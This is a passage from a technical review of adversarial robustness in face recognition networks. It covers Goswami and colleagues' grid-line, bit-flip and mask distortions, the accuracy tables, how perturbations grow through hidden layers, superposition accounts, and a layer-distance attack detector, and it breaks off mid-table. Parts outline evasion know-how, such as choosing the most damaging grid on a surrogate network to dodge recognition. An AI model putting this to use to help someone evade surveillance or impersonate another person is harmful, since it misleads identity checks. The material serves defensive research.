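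Two of the distortions can be applied to any image. The grid-line distortion draws between 4 and 10 black lines, each one pixel wide, from random points on the top and left edges of the photograph to points on the opposite edges. On a 112 by 112 image, each line covers about 112 of the 12,544 pixels, so four lines cover roughly 3.6% of the image and ten cover about 9%.

The second distortion flips bits in the stored pixel values. An image file usually holds each value as eight bits, and flipping the first changes the value by 128 on a scale of 0 to 255, the second by 64 and the third by 32. Goswami and colleagues flip the first bit in 3% of the pixels, the second in 5% and the third in 10%, and a pixel can be altered more than once. About 17% of the pixels change, and the root-mean-square change over the whole picture is about 28, compared with at most 8 for a sign attack with a bound of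 8/255. Flipping the last bit, which changes a value by 1, did not affect the deep networks, and flipping all three leading bits harmed them most.

The other three distortions cover part of the face with a mask, so the program first has to find the landmarks, which it does with the open-source library dlib. The eye band is a black strip across the full width of the image. With $y_e$ for the average height of the two eyes and $d$ for the distance between them, it blackens every pixel whose height $y$ satisfies

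$$y_e-\frac{d}{\psi}\ \le\ y\ \le\ y_e+\frac{d}{\psi}$$

where $\psi$ sets the width of the strip. If the eyes are 40 pixels apart and $\psi$ is 4, the strip is 20 pixels high. A second mask covers the forehead and brows. The third imitates a beard and follows the outline of the lower face, the nose and the mouth.

Each distortion affects a random half of the images, so about a quarter of the pairs have no distorted photographs, half have one, and a quarter have two.

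### What the five systems lost

The table gives the GAR at 1% FAR from the 2019 article, in per cent.

| Collection | Distortion | Commercial | OpenFace | VGG-Face | LightCNN | L-CSSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEDS | None | 24.1 | 66.7 | 60.1 | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| | Grid lines | 20.9 | 49.5 | 50.3 | 80.1 | 81.9 |
| | Bit flips | 14.5 | 43.8 | 45.0 | 71.5 | 83.4 |
| | Forehead and brows | 19.0 | 47.9 | 25.7 | 62.8 | 55.8 |
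| | Eye band | 0.0 | 16.4 | 10.9 | 26.7 | 27.3 |
| | Beard | 24.8 | 48.2 | 47.7 | 70.7 | 70.5 |
| PaSC | None | 40.3 | 39.4 | 31.2 | 60.1 | 61.2 |
| | Grid lines | 24.3 | 10.1 | 3.2 | 24.6 | 43.1 |
| | Bit flips | 19.1 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 29.5 | 36.9 |
| | Forehead and brows | 13.0 | 14.9 | 15.2 | 31.9 | 29.4 |
| | Eye band | 0.0 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 24.4 | 39.1 |
| | Beard | 6.2 | 22.6 | 24.0 | 38.1 | 39.8 |

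A few thin lines lower OpenFace's score on PaSC from 39.4% to 10.1% and LightCNN's from 60.1% to 24.6%. On MEDS, which has better-quality photographs, the same lines lower their scores by 17 and 9 points respectively. The eye band is the most damaging distortion on MEDS for every system.

The VGG-Face column needs some caution because there are two sets of clean baselines for that network. Goswami and colleagues' 2018 paper lists higher clean rates than the 2019 article but exactly the same distorted rates. On PaSC, the clean rate is 54.3% in the 2018 paper and 31.2% in the 2019 article. The 2018 text gives the loss from grid lines on PaSC as 28.1 points, which fits the 2019 clean rate, while the 2018 rate would make the loss 51 points. The 2019 article uses the higher baselines again in its tables on repairing the damage.

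Some of the rates are too low for lost detail alone to explain. The untouched quarter of the same-person pairs keep their old scores, so at the old threshold they alone would give VGG-Face a GAR of about 7.8% on PaSC, a quarter of its clean rate. The measured rates are 3.2% with grid lines and 1.3% with bit flips, so the threshold must have gone up. With the FAR fixed at 1%, that happens only if more pairs of strangers score highly. VGG-Face apparently gives two strangers similar embeddings when black lines cross both of their photographs. An airport gate that kept its old threshold would therefore have wrongly accepted more strangers, an error the table doesn't measure.

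By the same arithmetic, the commercial matcher's zeros under the eye band look odd, because its untouched pairs should have contributed about 6% on MEDS and 10% on PaSC. Goswami and colleagues suggest that too little of the face remains visible in PaSC's low-resolution images, but this doesn't account for the untouched pairs or for the zero on MEDS. Perhaps the matcher gave any two banded faces a very high score, or the count somehow included images that it could not process.

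### Whether deep networks suffer more

Goswami and colleagues describe these distortions in their 2018 abstract as "well handled by shallow learning methods", and they conclude that deep networks lose more accuracy than the commercial matcher, except when something covers the face. The PaSC results support this conclusion when the losses are measured in percentage points. Grid lines lowered the matcher's accuracy by 16 points and that of the four networks by 18 to 36. Bit flips lowered the matcher's accuracy by 21 points and that of the networks by 24 to 31.

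But the matcher recognises only 24% of same-person pairs on clean MEDS images, so it cannot lose 30 percentage points there. Dividing each system's loss by its clean rate gives a different comparison.

| Share of clean GAR lost | Grid lines, MEDS | Grid lines, PaSC | Bit flips, MEDS | Bit flips, PaSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 13% | 40% | 40% | 53% |
| OpenFace | 26% | 74% | 34% | 74% |
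| VGG-Face (2019 baseline) | 16% | 90% | 25% | 96% |
| LightCNN | 10% | 59% | 20% | 51% |
| L-CSSE | 8% | 30% | 6% | 40% |

L-CSSE loses a smaller share than the commercial matcher in all four columns, and LightCNN does so in three. OpenFace and VGG-Face lose a larger share in three. The deep networks differ more from one another than they consistently differ from non-deep systems. Goswami and colleagues attribute L-CSSE's resilience to its autoencoder design, which copes better with noise.

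On PaSC, the matcher loses 68% of its GAR with the forehead mask and 85% with the beard, larger shares than any of the networks lose. On MEDS, it loses a smaller share than the networks do with the forehead mask, and the beard barely changes its GAR, which rises by 0.7 points.

An operator choosing between the systems would care more about how well each performs under distortion than about how far its performance dropped. LightCNN and L-CSSE beat the commercial matcher under every distortion on both collections, although LightCNN's lead under grid lines on PaSC is only 0.3 points. The evidence in the matcher's favor comes from comparisons with OpenFace and VGG-Face under grid lines and bit flips on PaSC.

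It is also a single product of undisclosed design, so it hardly represents all face recognition without deep learning. Other non-deep methods appear to tolerate a good deal of occlusion, but they still lose accuracy. *Robust face recognition based on the wing loss and the $\ell_1$ regularization* (2025) tests several that describe a face as a combination of a few stored faces. The standard version, SRC, recognised 90.6% of faces with a tenth of the image blocked, 71.9% with half blocked and 53.1% with 70% blocked. At 70%, the best variant scored about 28 percentage points higher than SRC.

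### Learned perturbations and low resolution

Goswami and colleagues also ran DeepFool, a universal perturbation, the Carlini-Wagner $\ell_2$ attack and the elastic-net attack on VGG-Face. All four lowered its GAR considerably on PaSC but had much less effect on MEDS. Under DeepFool, GAR fell from 54.3% to 28.6% on PaSC and barely changed on MEDS, going from 78.4% to 78.8%, according to the 2019 article.

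These were weak versions of the attacks because the group computed the perturbations on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, and then applied them to faces. DeepFool and the $\ell_2$ attack get much of their strength from fitting the perturbation to each image, so the unchanged rate on MEDS is not evidence that VGG-Face was safe there.

In 2018, Goswami and colleagues called the damage from simple distortions equivalent to that from learned attacks. On PaSC, the simple distortions did more damage than DeepFool: grid lines reduced VGG-Face's score to 3.2%, and bit flips reduced it to 1.3%. But that comparison is between large, visible distortions and small perturbations not aimed at a face.

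To find out why MEDS held up better, Goswami and colleagues shrank its images in steps before applying the perturbations, then divided the GAR under attack by the GAR without an attack. (The same relative measure weakens their comparison with the commercial matcher.) The ratio fell steadily as the images got smaller, so low resolution increases the harm from the perturbations.

Grid lines do more damage to smaller images because a line stays one pixel wide when the picture shrinks, so halving the height and width doubles the share of the face that it covers. Bit flips affect the same share of pixels at any size, but a small image has fewer pixels for each eye or nostril, so the network has less intact detail to average out the errors.

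The effect probably levels off once an image has more detail than the network can use. The eyes are 90 pixels apart in the more compressed version of MBGC and 120 apart in the other. Distortion lowered LightCNN's GAR by about the same proportion on both, from 86.9% to 75.4% on the more compressed version and from 88.5% to 75.9% on the other. VGG-Face kept about 85% of its GAR on both.

### Newer networks under similar damage

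*OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the closest modern counterpart. It applied 20 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) and tested 19 networks and three commercial services. None of the corruptions is a grid, but salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, resembles the bit flips. Random occlusion places blocks of varying shape and size over the face. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each of six networks judged correctly, averaged over the five levels.

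| Network | Clean | Salt-and-pepper noise | Random occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (2015) | 99.2 | 76.7 | 93.7 |
| SphereFace (2017) | 98.2 | 62.8 | 86.1 |
| ArcFace (2019) | 99.5 | 88.9 | 94.6 |
| AdaFace (2022) | 99.8 | 87.1 | 98.4 |
| TransFace (2023) | 99.8 | 79.2 | 97.4 |
| TopoFR (2024) | 99.8 | 70.7 | 98.1 |

The three newest networks handle covered regions clearly better than the older ones. Newer networks are not consistently better at handling noise, and TopoFR, the most recent, does worse than FaceNet. Kang and colleagues find that accuracy on clean images is generally a poor predictor of accuracy on corrupted ones. They suspect that the networks rely too heavily on fine detail, which noise destroys first. JPEG compression barely affects accuracy, with AdaFace still at 99.5%.

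These percentages look milder than the 2019 GARs, partly because they are calculated differently. Half of LFW's pairs show the same person, so guessing scores 50%, and the error rate is the average of the false rejection and false acceptance rates. AdaFace's 87.1% means that these two rates add up to about 26% even at a well-chosen threshold. At 1% FAR, its GAR under salt-and-pepper noise is therefore at most about 75%, and TopoFR's is at most about 42%.

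LFW is also an easy collection. ArcFace and AdaFace accept more than 99% of its same-person pairs at 0.01% FAR, according to *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025). *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) dismisses such saturated benchmarks as uninformative. Noise makes the networks' results differ again, so the corrupted version is still informative. The damage would probably be greater on poorer photographs, such as those in PaSC.

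Many distorted images never reach the comparison stage in the commercial services. The three services found no face in 86% to 100% of the images with salt-and-pepper noise and in 30% to 40% of those with random occlusion. Goswami and colleagues saw a similar effect with the Viola-Jones detector, a method from 2001, which found a face in about 60% of their distorted images. A missed face at a border gate only sends the traveller to an officer, but it can let someone evade a police search.

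Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used surgical masks to test covered features on a large scale. *Masked Face Recognition under Different Backbones* compared networks on 100,000 pairs at 0.01% FAR, a hundred times stricter than Goswami's setting. A 100-layer ResNet fell from 99.1% on bare faces to 80.9% on masked ones, and a 50-layer one fell from 96.9% to 65.1%. When masked faces made up 15% of the training data, the best 100-layer version scored 99.1% on bare faces and 90.1% on masked ones. Much of the loss therefore comes from the training data, but the gain may be smaller on photographs from other sources, since the training and test photographs came from the same one.

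Tests with artificial masks may also underestimate errors. *MoDE* (2025), which proposes a recogniser for covered faces, finds real obstructions harder than drawn ones because they vary more in position, extent and shape. Low resolution makes covered faces even harder to recognise. *FaceMoE* (2026), a network built for small images, performs almost as well under mild blur or compression, but its performance drops significantly on the low-resolution TinyFace collection when a mask covers the eyes, nose or mouth.

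### Whether visible damage counts as an attack

Kang and colleagues call such changes common corruptions and distinguish them from adversarial perturbations. Work on general image recognition also separates the two. *MoireDB* (2025) treats resistance to corruption and resistance to attack as separate measurements, and *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) describes attacks as the worst case and corruptions as possibly the more realistic threat.

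Goswami and colleagues call all five of their distortions adversarial because they define the term as any operation that makes the network change a correct answer. This definition would include a smear on the lens. They argue that an attacker doesn't need sophisticated methods if a few black lines will do. They also point out that such distortions occur in ordinary use, for instance in the laminated photograph of an old passport or when a man has grown a beard. The experiment fits this second argument, about accidental distortions, better than the first, about deliberate attacks.

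Tests with random lines measure the average effect, but an attacker would look for the most damaging lines. Someone trying to avoid recognition could draw a few hundred random grids, score each on a surrogate network and keep the one that works best. That would be a genuine black-box attack, and it would presumably do more harm than the table shows. Impersonation seems harder, because an attacker can rarely draw lines on the photograph on file. On PaSC, where strangers' scores seem to have risen, both photographs in the comparison were probably distorted.

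The name also matters for the group's detector, because its main training set consisted of these five distortions. A black band across the eyes is much easier to spot than a change of a few steps in each pixel's value.

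## What a perturbation does in the hidden layers

Changing each pixel's value by a few steps barely alters a photograph, yet it can move the embedding across the similarity threshold, so the change must grow between the input and the embedding. In a plain stack of layers such as VGG-Face, the change passes through every layer in turn, so researchers can compare the activations of the clean and altered photographs at each layer.

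### How much a change can grow

Write $h_i=\phi_i(x)$ for the response of layer $i$ to the clean photograph and $h_i'=\phi_i(x+\delta)$ for its response to the altered one. The change at that layer has size $d_i=\|h_i'-h_i\|_2$, starting from $d_0=\|\delta\|_2$ at the pixels. Each layer has a maximum gain $L_i$, the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two inputs, so $d_i\le L_i\,d_{i-1}$. Applying this to one layer after another gives

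$$d_n\ \le\ L_n\,d_{n-1}\ \le\ L_nL_{n-1}\,d_{n-2}\ \le\ \dots\ \le\ \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}L_i\Big)\,\|\delta\|_2$$

For a convolutional layer, which only multiplies and adds, $L_i$ is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, the most the matrix can stretch any input. ReLU has a gain of at most 1, because replacing negative values with zero never moves two numbers further apart. Pooling that keeps the largest value in each block can't increase the distance either, if the blocks don't overlap.

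Suppose a perturbation changes the pixels by 1% of the photograph's norm, and each of three layers triples the change while leaving the overall size of the activations the same. The change is 3% after one layer, 9% after two and 27% after three. In a deeper network, a much smaller increase at each layer can produce a similar total. If each of VGG-Face's 20 intermediate layers multiplied the change by 1.2, 1% would become 38%.

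Percentages are more useful here than absolute sizes, because a network can change the scale of its activations. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow et al., 2014), which introduced FGSM, describes how this happens in training with perturbed hidden layers. Activations with no upper limit can grow until a perturbation of fixed size is small by comparison.

The bound is usually far too high to predict anything. A gain of 3 at each of 20 layers would allow the change to grow about 3.5 billion times, but two embeddings of length 1 can never be more than 2 apart. The bound is too high mainly because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. For example, if one layer multiplies its first input by 3 and its second by 1/3, and the next layer does the reverse, each has a gain of 3 and the bound is 9, but together they return every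 input unchanged. ReLU also removes part of the change, since a unit whose input is negative for both photographs outputs zero for both. And $L_i$ has to hold for every possible input, including images that look nothing like a face.

An attacker searches for a direction that many layers stretch in succession. Random noise has no preferred direction, so with 37,632 inputs, only about 1/194 of its length lies along any given direction. If each of the three layers in the example triples the change along one direction and leaves all others unchanged, a perturbation in that direction grows from 1% to 27%, while random noise of the same size grows to only about 1.01%. Real layers stretch many directions, so the gap is less extreme. Goodfellow and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why training on noisy images gives poor protection against attacks. They note that the expected dot product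 of zero-mean noise with any fixed vector is zero.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, compared an adversarial attack with random noise on a vision transformer that classifies everyday photographs. They took images on which an attack with a bound of 0.02 (about 5/255) had succeeded. When they added random noise to these images instead, the network still classified 98% of them correctly. The comparison is fair only if the noise was as large as the attack's perturbation, and the size of the noise is not given in their table.

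A perturbation need not keep growing all the way to the output. *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis (LSA) framework* (2022) measures the relative error between clean and altered activations at each layer, and in one of its networks the error is highest at the second trainable layer.

### Filters that respond to the grid

Measuring the size of a change doesn't show what the change consists of. To examine this, Goswami and colleagues displayed the activations of individual filters in VGG-Face for photographs with and without a distortion. Their pictures, published in 2019, come from conv3_2, the second convolutional layer in the network's third group of layers, and pool3, the pooling step at the end of that group. One set shows the effect of black grid lines and the other the effect of the artificial beard. They interpret the pictures as showing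 that many filters mainly encode the grid or the beard instead of the face.

They interpret this as a side effect of the network's sensitivity to fine differences between faces. Such a network also responds to noise, and since each layer builds on the one before, the noise ends up in the embedding. Their layer-distance detector and their removal of disturbed filters are both based on this interpretation.

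Filters can be expected to respond to a black line because it has two strong edges. Each value at this depth depends on a patch of the photograph only a few dozen pixels wide, and within such a patch a grid line looks much like the frame of a pair of glasses. A filter that responds strongly to the line may therefore be doing what it learned to do, and later layers may or may not reduce the effect of that response.

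The pictures are also selected examples, covering two of the 20 intermediate layers and two of the five distortions. They don't show what share of the filters was affected or how much of the disturbance reached the embedding. Both distortions are plainly visible in the photograph, but a perturbation of 8/255 might leave no recognisable pattern at conv3_2, because it can spread thinly over many filters and grow mostly in later layers.

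For less visible attacks, Goswami and colleagues infer that an adversarial image's intermediate features must differ from the original's because its final features do. This is correct for a network in which each layer takes input only from the one before it, since identical activations at any layer would lead to identical outputs. But the difference could be tiny at most layers, and a detector needs one larger than the ordinary variation between photographs.

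### Where the right answer gives way to the wrong one

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, followed attacked images through two ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A ResNet consists of blocks, each a few layers with a shortcut around them. After each block $l$, they averaged the activations of all the training images in a class $c$ and scaled the average to length 1 to get a class centre $\mu_c^l$. They then compared the activation $h^l$ of each test image with every centre:

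$$s_c^l=\frac{h^l\cdot\mu_c^l}{\|h^l\|\,\|\mu_c^l\|}$$

A clean image becomes steadily more similar to the centre of its own class as it passes through the network. An attacked image moves from its own class towards a wrong one, fastest in the last blocks. The published curves are averages over a class, so the gradual drift could also come from individual images that switch abruptly at different depths.

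If the error arises mostly late in the network, the middle blocks might still give the right answer. Sun and colleagues tested this on 10,000 clean images and 10,000 images attacked with AutoPGD, a refined version of PGD, using a bound of 8/255 and 20 steps. They flagged every image whose combined similarity was below 0.6855 for all ten classes, which caught 80.28% of the attacked images on ResNet-20. They kept the network's normal answer for unflagged images. For flagged images, blocks 2, 3 and 4 each voted for the class with the nearest centre. The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images.

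| Method | ResNet-20, clean | ResNet-20, attacked | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal output | 92.03% | 4.91% | 92.24% | 4.9% |
| Vote of the middle blocks | 82.77% | 44.17% | 80.01% | 46.1% |
| Adversarial training | 77.64% | 52.94% | 78.48% | 50.74% |

The middle blocks retain information that the output has lost, though the vote still gets more than half of the attacked images wrong. The vote's measured accuracy is probably too high, because Sun and colleagues chose the three blocks for their accuracy on attacked images. The attack also targeted only the network's output. An attacker who knew about the vote could target the middle blocks directly, as the feature-copying attacks of Sabour and Rozsa do. So the experiment shows where in the network the error occurs for one kind of attack, but it's weak evidence that the middle of a network is harder to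 fool.

Yousefi and Debroy (2026), in *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*, examined how unusual altered activations look at different depths. In their setting, a small device runs the first layers of a network and sends the activations over a wireless link to a server, which runs the rest. An attacker intercepts the activations and replaces them with forged ones.

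To make the forgeries, the attacker trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and rebuilds the input from it. With $z_o$ for the code of the real activation and $z_t$ for a randomly drawn target code, the attacker rebuilds an activation from the mixture

$$z_\nu=(1-\nu)\,z_o+\nu\,z_t$$

where $\nu$ sets the strength of the attack. The detector uses another autoencoder, trained only on real activations, and flags inputs that it rebuilds poorly or that have unusual codes, with an allowance for radio noise. The table gives its AUROC, the probability that a forged activation gets a higher anomaly score than a real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The networks classified CIFAR-100 photographs, with $\nu=0.8$ and severe radio noise.

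| Network | Layers tested, early to late | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 12, 16, 18, 20 | 1.000, 1.000, 0.994, 0.555 |
| AlexNet | 3, 6, 8, 10 | 0.953, 0.768, 0.918, 0.567 |
| MobileNet | 20, 40, 50 | 0.819, 0.981, 0.926 |

Yousefi and Debroy conclude that forged activations become harder to distinguish from real ones in deeper layers. The VGG19 results fit this conclusion best, but almost all of the decline occurs at layer 20, where the AUROC ranges from 0.555 to 0.853 across attack strengths without consistently rising or falling as the attack gets stronger. In AlexNet, the decline is uneven. In MobileNet, forged activations are hardest to distinguish in the earliest layer, which they attribute partly to early features being more sensitive to noise.

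The autoencoder apparently copies early activations poorly, which may also be a simpler reason why early forgeries stand out. At $\nu=0$ the attacker mixes in nothing and only compresses and rebuilds the activation, but the attack still succeeded in 83% of cases at AlexNet's layer 3 and in 77% at VGG19's layer 12. A detector would pick up these copying errors regardless of the attacker's goal.

### Far from the original but normal for someone else

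Sun and colleagues measured which class an activation resembles, while Yousefi and Debroy measured whether it resembles real activations. Both results would make sense if a deep activation can be far from that of the original image and still be normal for another class or, in a face network, another person. Early layers respond to edges and textures, so an adversarial image has to reproduce many local details correctly to look normal there. The last layers of a classifier gather each class into a tight cluster, and an activation inside the wrong cluster does not show which class the image originally belonged to.

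Sun and colleagues' choice of blocks supports this. They left the final blocks out of their detection score because similarities there were too high to separate attacked images from clean ones. In the middle blocks, an attacked image is moving from one class's cluster to another's, and their detector picks up its weak resemblance to both classes.

But the fact makes both results possible without implying either. Yousefi and Debroy forged a new activation at each depth instead of following one perturbation through the network, so their figures compare separate attacks and can't establish that a change in the pixels looks more normal as it moves through the network. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) starts from nearly the opposite hypothesis, that attacked images depart from normal data more evidently in later hidden layers than in the initial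 representation. The two views are compatible if the departure starts small, because the perturbation is nearly invisible in the pixels, then grows, and finally shrinks as the activation approaches the wrong cluster. Testing this would require measuring how far the same attacked images are from their originals and from normal data at every layer.

Unlike with these classifiers, an attacker can fool a face matcher without moving the embedding into anyone's cluster. An impersonator attacking ArcFace needs to turn the embedding by only about 21 degrees, which leaves it much closer to the impersonator's clean photograph than to the victim's. Under the system's threshold, it could still pass for another ordinary photograph of the impersonator.

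A dodger's embedding has to move further, past the threshold angle of 69 degrees from their own record, but it can move in any direction. It may end up close to nobody on file. The embeddings of travellers the system has never seen are also close to nobody on file, so distance from all known people can't count as a sign of attack. An embedding can therefore look normal more easily than a classifier's last layer can, and a perturbation is more likely to be detectable in earlier layers.

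### Why trained networks are vulnerable

The growth bound describes how a perturbation can spread, but it does not explain why training produces layers that stretch some directions so strongly. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to near-linearity in high dimension, the effect in the earlier weighted-sum example, where tens of thousands of tiny contributions all push the score the same way. If this explanation is right, doubling $\delta$ should roughly double the change at every hidden layer, and the change should be spread over many units, with no single unit responding unusually.

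The success of FGSM is good evidence that the network is close to linear near the original image, because a single straight step would fail if the gradient soon became misleading. FGSM also works on faces, as in the Tiger Woods example by Deb and colleagues. But the iterated attack lowered the similarity score much further in that example, so the network isn't close to linear over the whole distance. Stevinson and colleagues object that linearity makes gradient attacks possible but doesn't determine which directions are sensitive. A good account of vulnerability should predict the perturbation.

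Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that networks learn patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. People don't notice these patterns, but nothing in training stops a network from using them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) describes the best-known evidence, which comes from training on deliberately wrong labels. Experimenters perturb a photograph of a dog, for example, until a network classifies it as a cat, and then label it "cat". A new network trained on such images classifies unperturbed photographs correctly, so the perturbations must have contained real information about the target class.

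If fragile features are the cause, a perturbed face should produce many of the same hidden activations as a real photograph of the target, and the deep layers should look normal for that person. The drift towards the wrong class that Sun and colleagues measured fits this prediction but doesn't confirm it, because any successful attack on a classifier has to move the input into the wrong class. A direct test on faces would be to repeat the mislabelling experiment with a recognition network and check whether the new network can match unaltered photographs.

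The third explanation, superposition, concerns how a network stores features. A layer with $n$ units can represent more than $n$ features if it assigns them directions that are not all perpendicular. Let $v_j$ be the direction of feature $j$, with length 1, and $a_j$ its strength. Reading feature $j$ from the layer then gives

$$v_j^\top h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It stays small for an ordinary photograph, which activates only a few features at once. An attacker can activate a hundred unrelated features by 0.05 each. If each overlaps with the target feature by 0.1, the target reading rises by $100\times0.05\times0.1=0.5$, although nothing in the picture corresponds to the target feature. The next layer receives the false reading as input, and the attacker can exploit the overlaps there as well.

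Elhage and colleagues, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), found that vulnerability in small artificial networks closely followed the number of features per dimension, but they hesitated to extend this to real networks. Gorton and Lewis repeated the test on networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where features lay in opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced superposition. Finding the effect in both directions is fairly strong evidence that the link is causal, at least in networks this simple.

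Nobody can directly count the features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of features, with only a few active at once. They applied the autoencoders to a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet and counted the active features in 100,000 images per condition.

| Stage | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
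| Residual stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Residual stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Residual stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Residual stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

In the last stage, PGD raises the number of active features to 2.8 times the clean level, while under FGSM the number returns almost to normal. Superposition predicts the PGD pattern, because errors accumulate and an iterated attack can exploit them better. If perturbations only reproduced the target's usual features, the count should have stayed roughly the same. The result also complicates the idea that attacked activations become normal in deeper layers, since an activation may lie close to the wrong class's centre and still contain hundreds of features that ordinary images don't activate together. However, a sparse autoencoder may need extra features to rebuild any unfamiliar activation, whatever the cause.

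Stevinson and colleagues made the prediction more specific. In a two-layer linear network where $W_e$ maps the inputs to the hidden units, the best perturbation for moving an image from class $j$ to class $k$ is

$$\delta\ \propto\ W_e^\top(w_k-w_j)$$

with $w_j$ and $w_k$ the directions from which the network reads the two classes. The perturbation changes each input according to how much its direction overlaps with the difference between the classes. Perturbations computed by PGD agreed closely with this formula, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the hidden layer had as many units as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack that left the true class unchanged. Transfer between separately trained networks rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the training data pushed them towards the same arrangement of features.

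Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. With 2 units in that layer, the overlaps between classes predicted well how an attack would affect the other eight classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With 10 units, the correlation fell to 0.16, but vulnerability hardly changed. Under an attack of 2/255, the 2-unit network classified 11.5% of images correctly and the 10-unit network 13.8%. They argue from this that reduced capacity does not explain the vulnerability. The result also suggests that most of the weakness in these transformers lies somewhere other than the overlap between classes at the output, possibly in earlier layers. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary, and their work on hidden layers is preliminary.

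The evidence for superposition comes from toy networks and object classifiers, but face networks should have plenty of superposition too, because an embedding of a few hundred numbers can't hold a perpendicular direction for each of the nearly 100,000 people in LightCNN's training data. Li and Shao found that attacks transfer more easily between margin-trained face networks. This might be because the networks arrange these directions similarly, although shared fragile features would have the same effect. The idea is easy to test in face networks trained as classifiers, since their training weights already contain one direction per person. Researchers could compute the overlaps between these directions, run an impersonation attack and check whether the similarity to other people shifts as expected from the overlaps.

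## Detecting attacks by comparing each layer with its average response

Goswami and colleagues expected an altered photograph to produce unusual activations somewhere in a face network's hidden layers, so they built a detector to look for them. They first recorded each layer's average response to ordinary faces. For a new photograph, the detector measures how far each layer's response is from that average and passes the distances to a small classifier, which labels the image as clean or distorted. The method doesn't change the face network.

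### The algorithm

Goswami and colleagues started with 50,248 frontal photographs from Multi-PIE, the laboratory collection, and picked 40,000 at random. They ran each one through the network and averaged every activation in every layer. With $\phi_i(I_j)$ for the response of layer $i$ to photograph $I_j$, the layer's average response is

$$\mu_i=\frac{1}{40{,}000}\sum_{j=1}^{40{,}000}\phi_i(I_j)$$

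A layer's average response contains one average for each unit in the layer. A face matcher has no fixed classes to average separately, so the detector has to use the same averages for everyone.

For a new photograph $I$, the detector calculates one number per layer, the Canberra distance between the layer's response and its average:

$$\Psi_i(I,\mu)=\sum_{z=1}^{\lambda_i}\frac{|\phi_i(I)_z-\mu_{iz}|}{|\phi_i(I)_z|+|\mu_{iz}|}$$

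Here $z$ runs over the $\lambda_i$ units of the layer. VGG-Face yields 20 distances for each photograph and LightCNN yields 13.

A support vector machine (SVM) then learns which combinations of distances indicate a distorted photograph. An SVM is a classifier that separates two groups of training examples with a boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. The training set had 10,000 clean Multi-PIE photographs that weren't used in the averaging and another 10,000 distorted ones, 2,000 for each of the five visible distortions: grid lines, flipped bits, and masks over the forehead, eyes and lower face. For VGG-Face, this gives a training table of 20,000 rows and 20 columns. Goswami and colleagues tried a grid of settings for the SVM and kept the best.

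Once trained, the SVM gives each photograph a score for belonging to the distorted group, and the system flags any photograph that scores above a threshold. The network already computes the activations to recognise the face, so the detector adds little computation.

### One distance by hand

Suppose a layer has three units whose averages are 1, 0.5 and 5, and a photograph produces the activations 2, 0 and 5. The distance is

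$$\frac{|2-1|}{2+1}+\frac{|0-0.5|}{0+0.5}+\frac{|5-5|}{5+5}=\frac13+1+0\approx1.33$$

Most of this comes from the middle unit, although its activation fell by only 0.5. No unit can add more than 1, and a unit adds exactly 1 whenever its activation is zero and its average is not. If the last unit had jumped from 5 to 50, it would have added 45/55, or about 0.82, still less than the middle unit's contribution. In a Euclidean distance, the jump of 45 would have far outweighed the other changes.

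The Canberra distance therefore depends heavily on how many units are silent. ReLU sets many activations to exactly zero, but a unit's average over 40,000 photographs is zero only if the unit was silent for all of them. If the detector uses activations taken after ReLU, nearly every silent unit adds 1 to the distance. In a layer of 100,000 units with 60,000 silent, the silent units alone add close to 60,000.

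Different distortions could then change the distance in opposite directions. Most of a black band has no edges for edge-detecting filters to respond to, so more units may become inactive and the distance may grow. Flipped bits scatter sharp edges over smooth skin and may activate units that would otherwise be inactive. Each of these units then adds less than 1, so the distance may shrink. Goswami and colleagues describe a distorted image as one whose layers deviate substantially from the average, but the SVM can learn any pattern in the distances, including unusually small ones.

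The sum also discards the identity of the units. Two photographs that disturb entirely different filters can end up with the same 20 distances.

### Accuracy on the visible distortions

Goswami and colleagues tested the detector on PaSC and MEDS, two collections they had not used to train it. Half the images in each test were distorted, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They report accuracy at the equal error rate, with the threshold set so that the detector wrongly flags the same share of clean photographs as it misses of distorted ones. An accuracy of 85% therefore means it flags 15% of the clean photographs and misses 15% of the distorted ones.

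They compared it with two other detectors from 2017. Adaptive noise reduction, by Liang and colleagues, smooths the image, reduces the number of brightness levels and checks whether the network's answer changes. Bayesian uncertainty, by Feinman and colleagues, runs the image through the network several times with randomly chosen units switched off and measures how much the output varies. The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, from Goswami and colleagues' 2019 article.

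| Collection | Distortion | Layer averages, VGG-Face | Layer averages, LightCNN | Adaptive noise reduction | Bayesian uncertainty |
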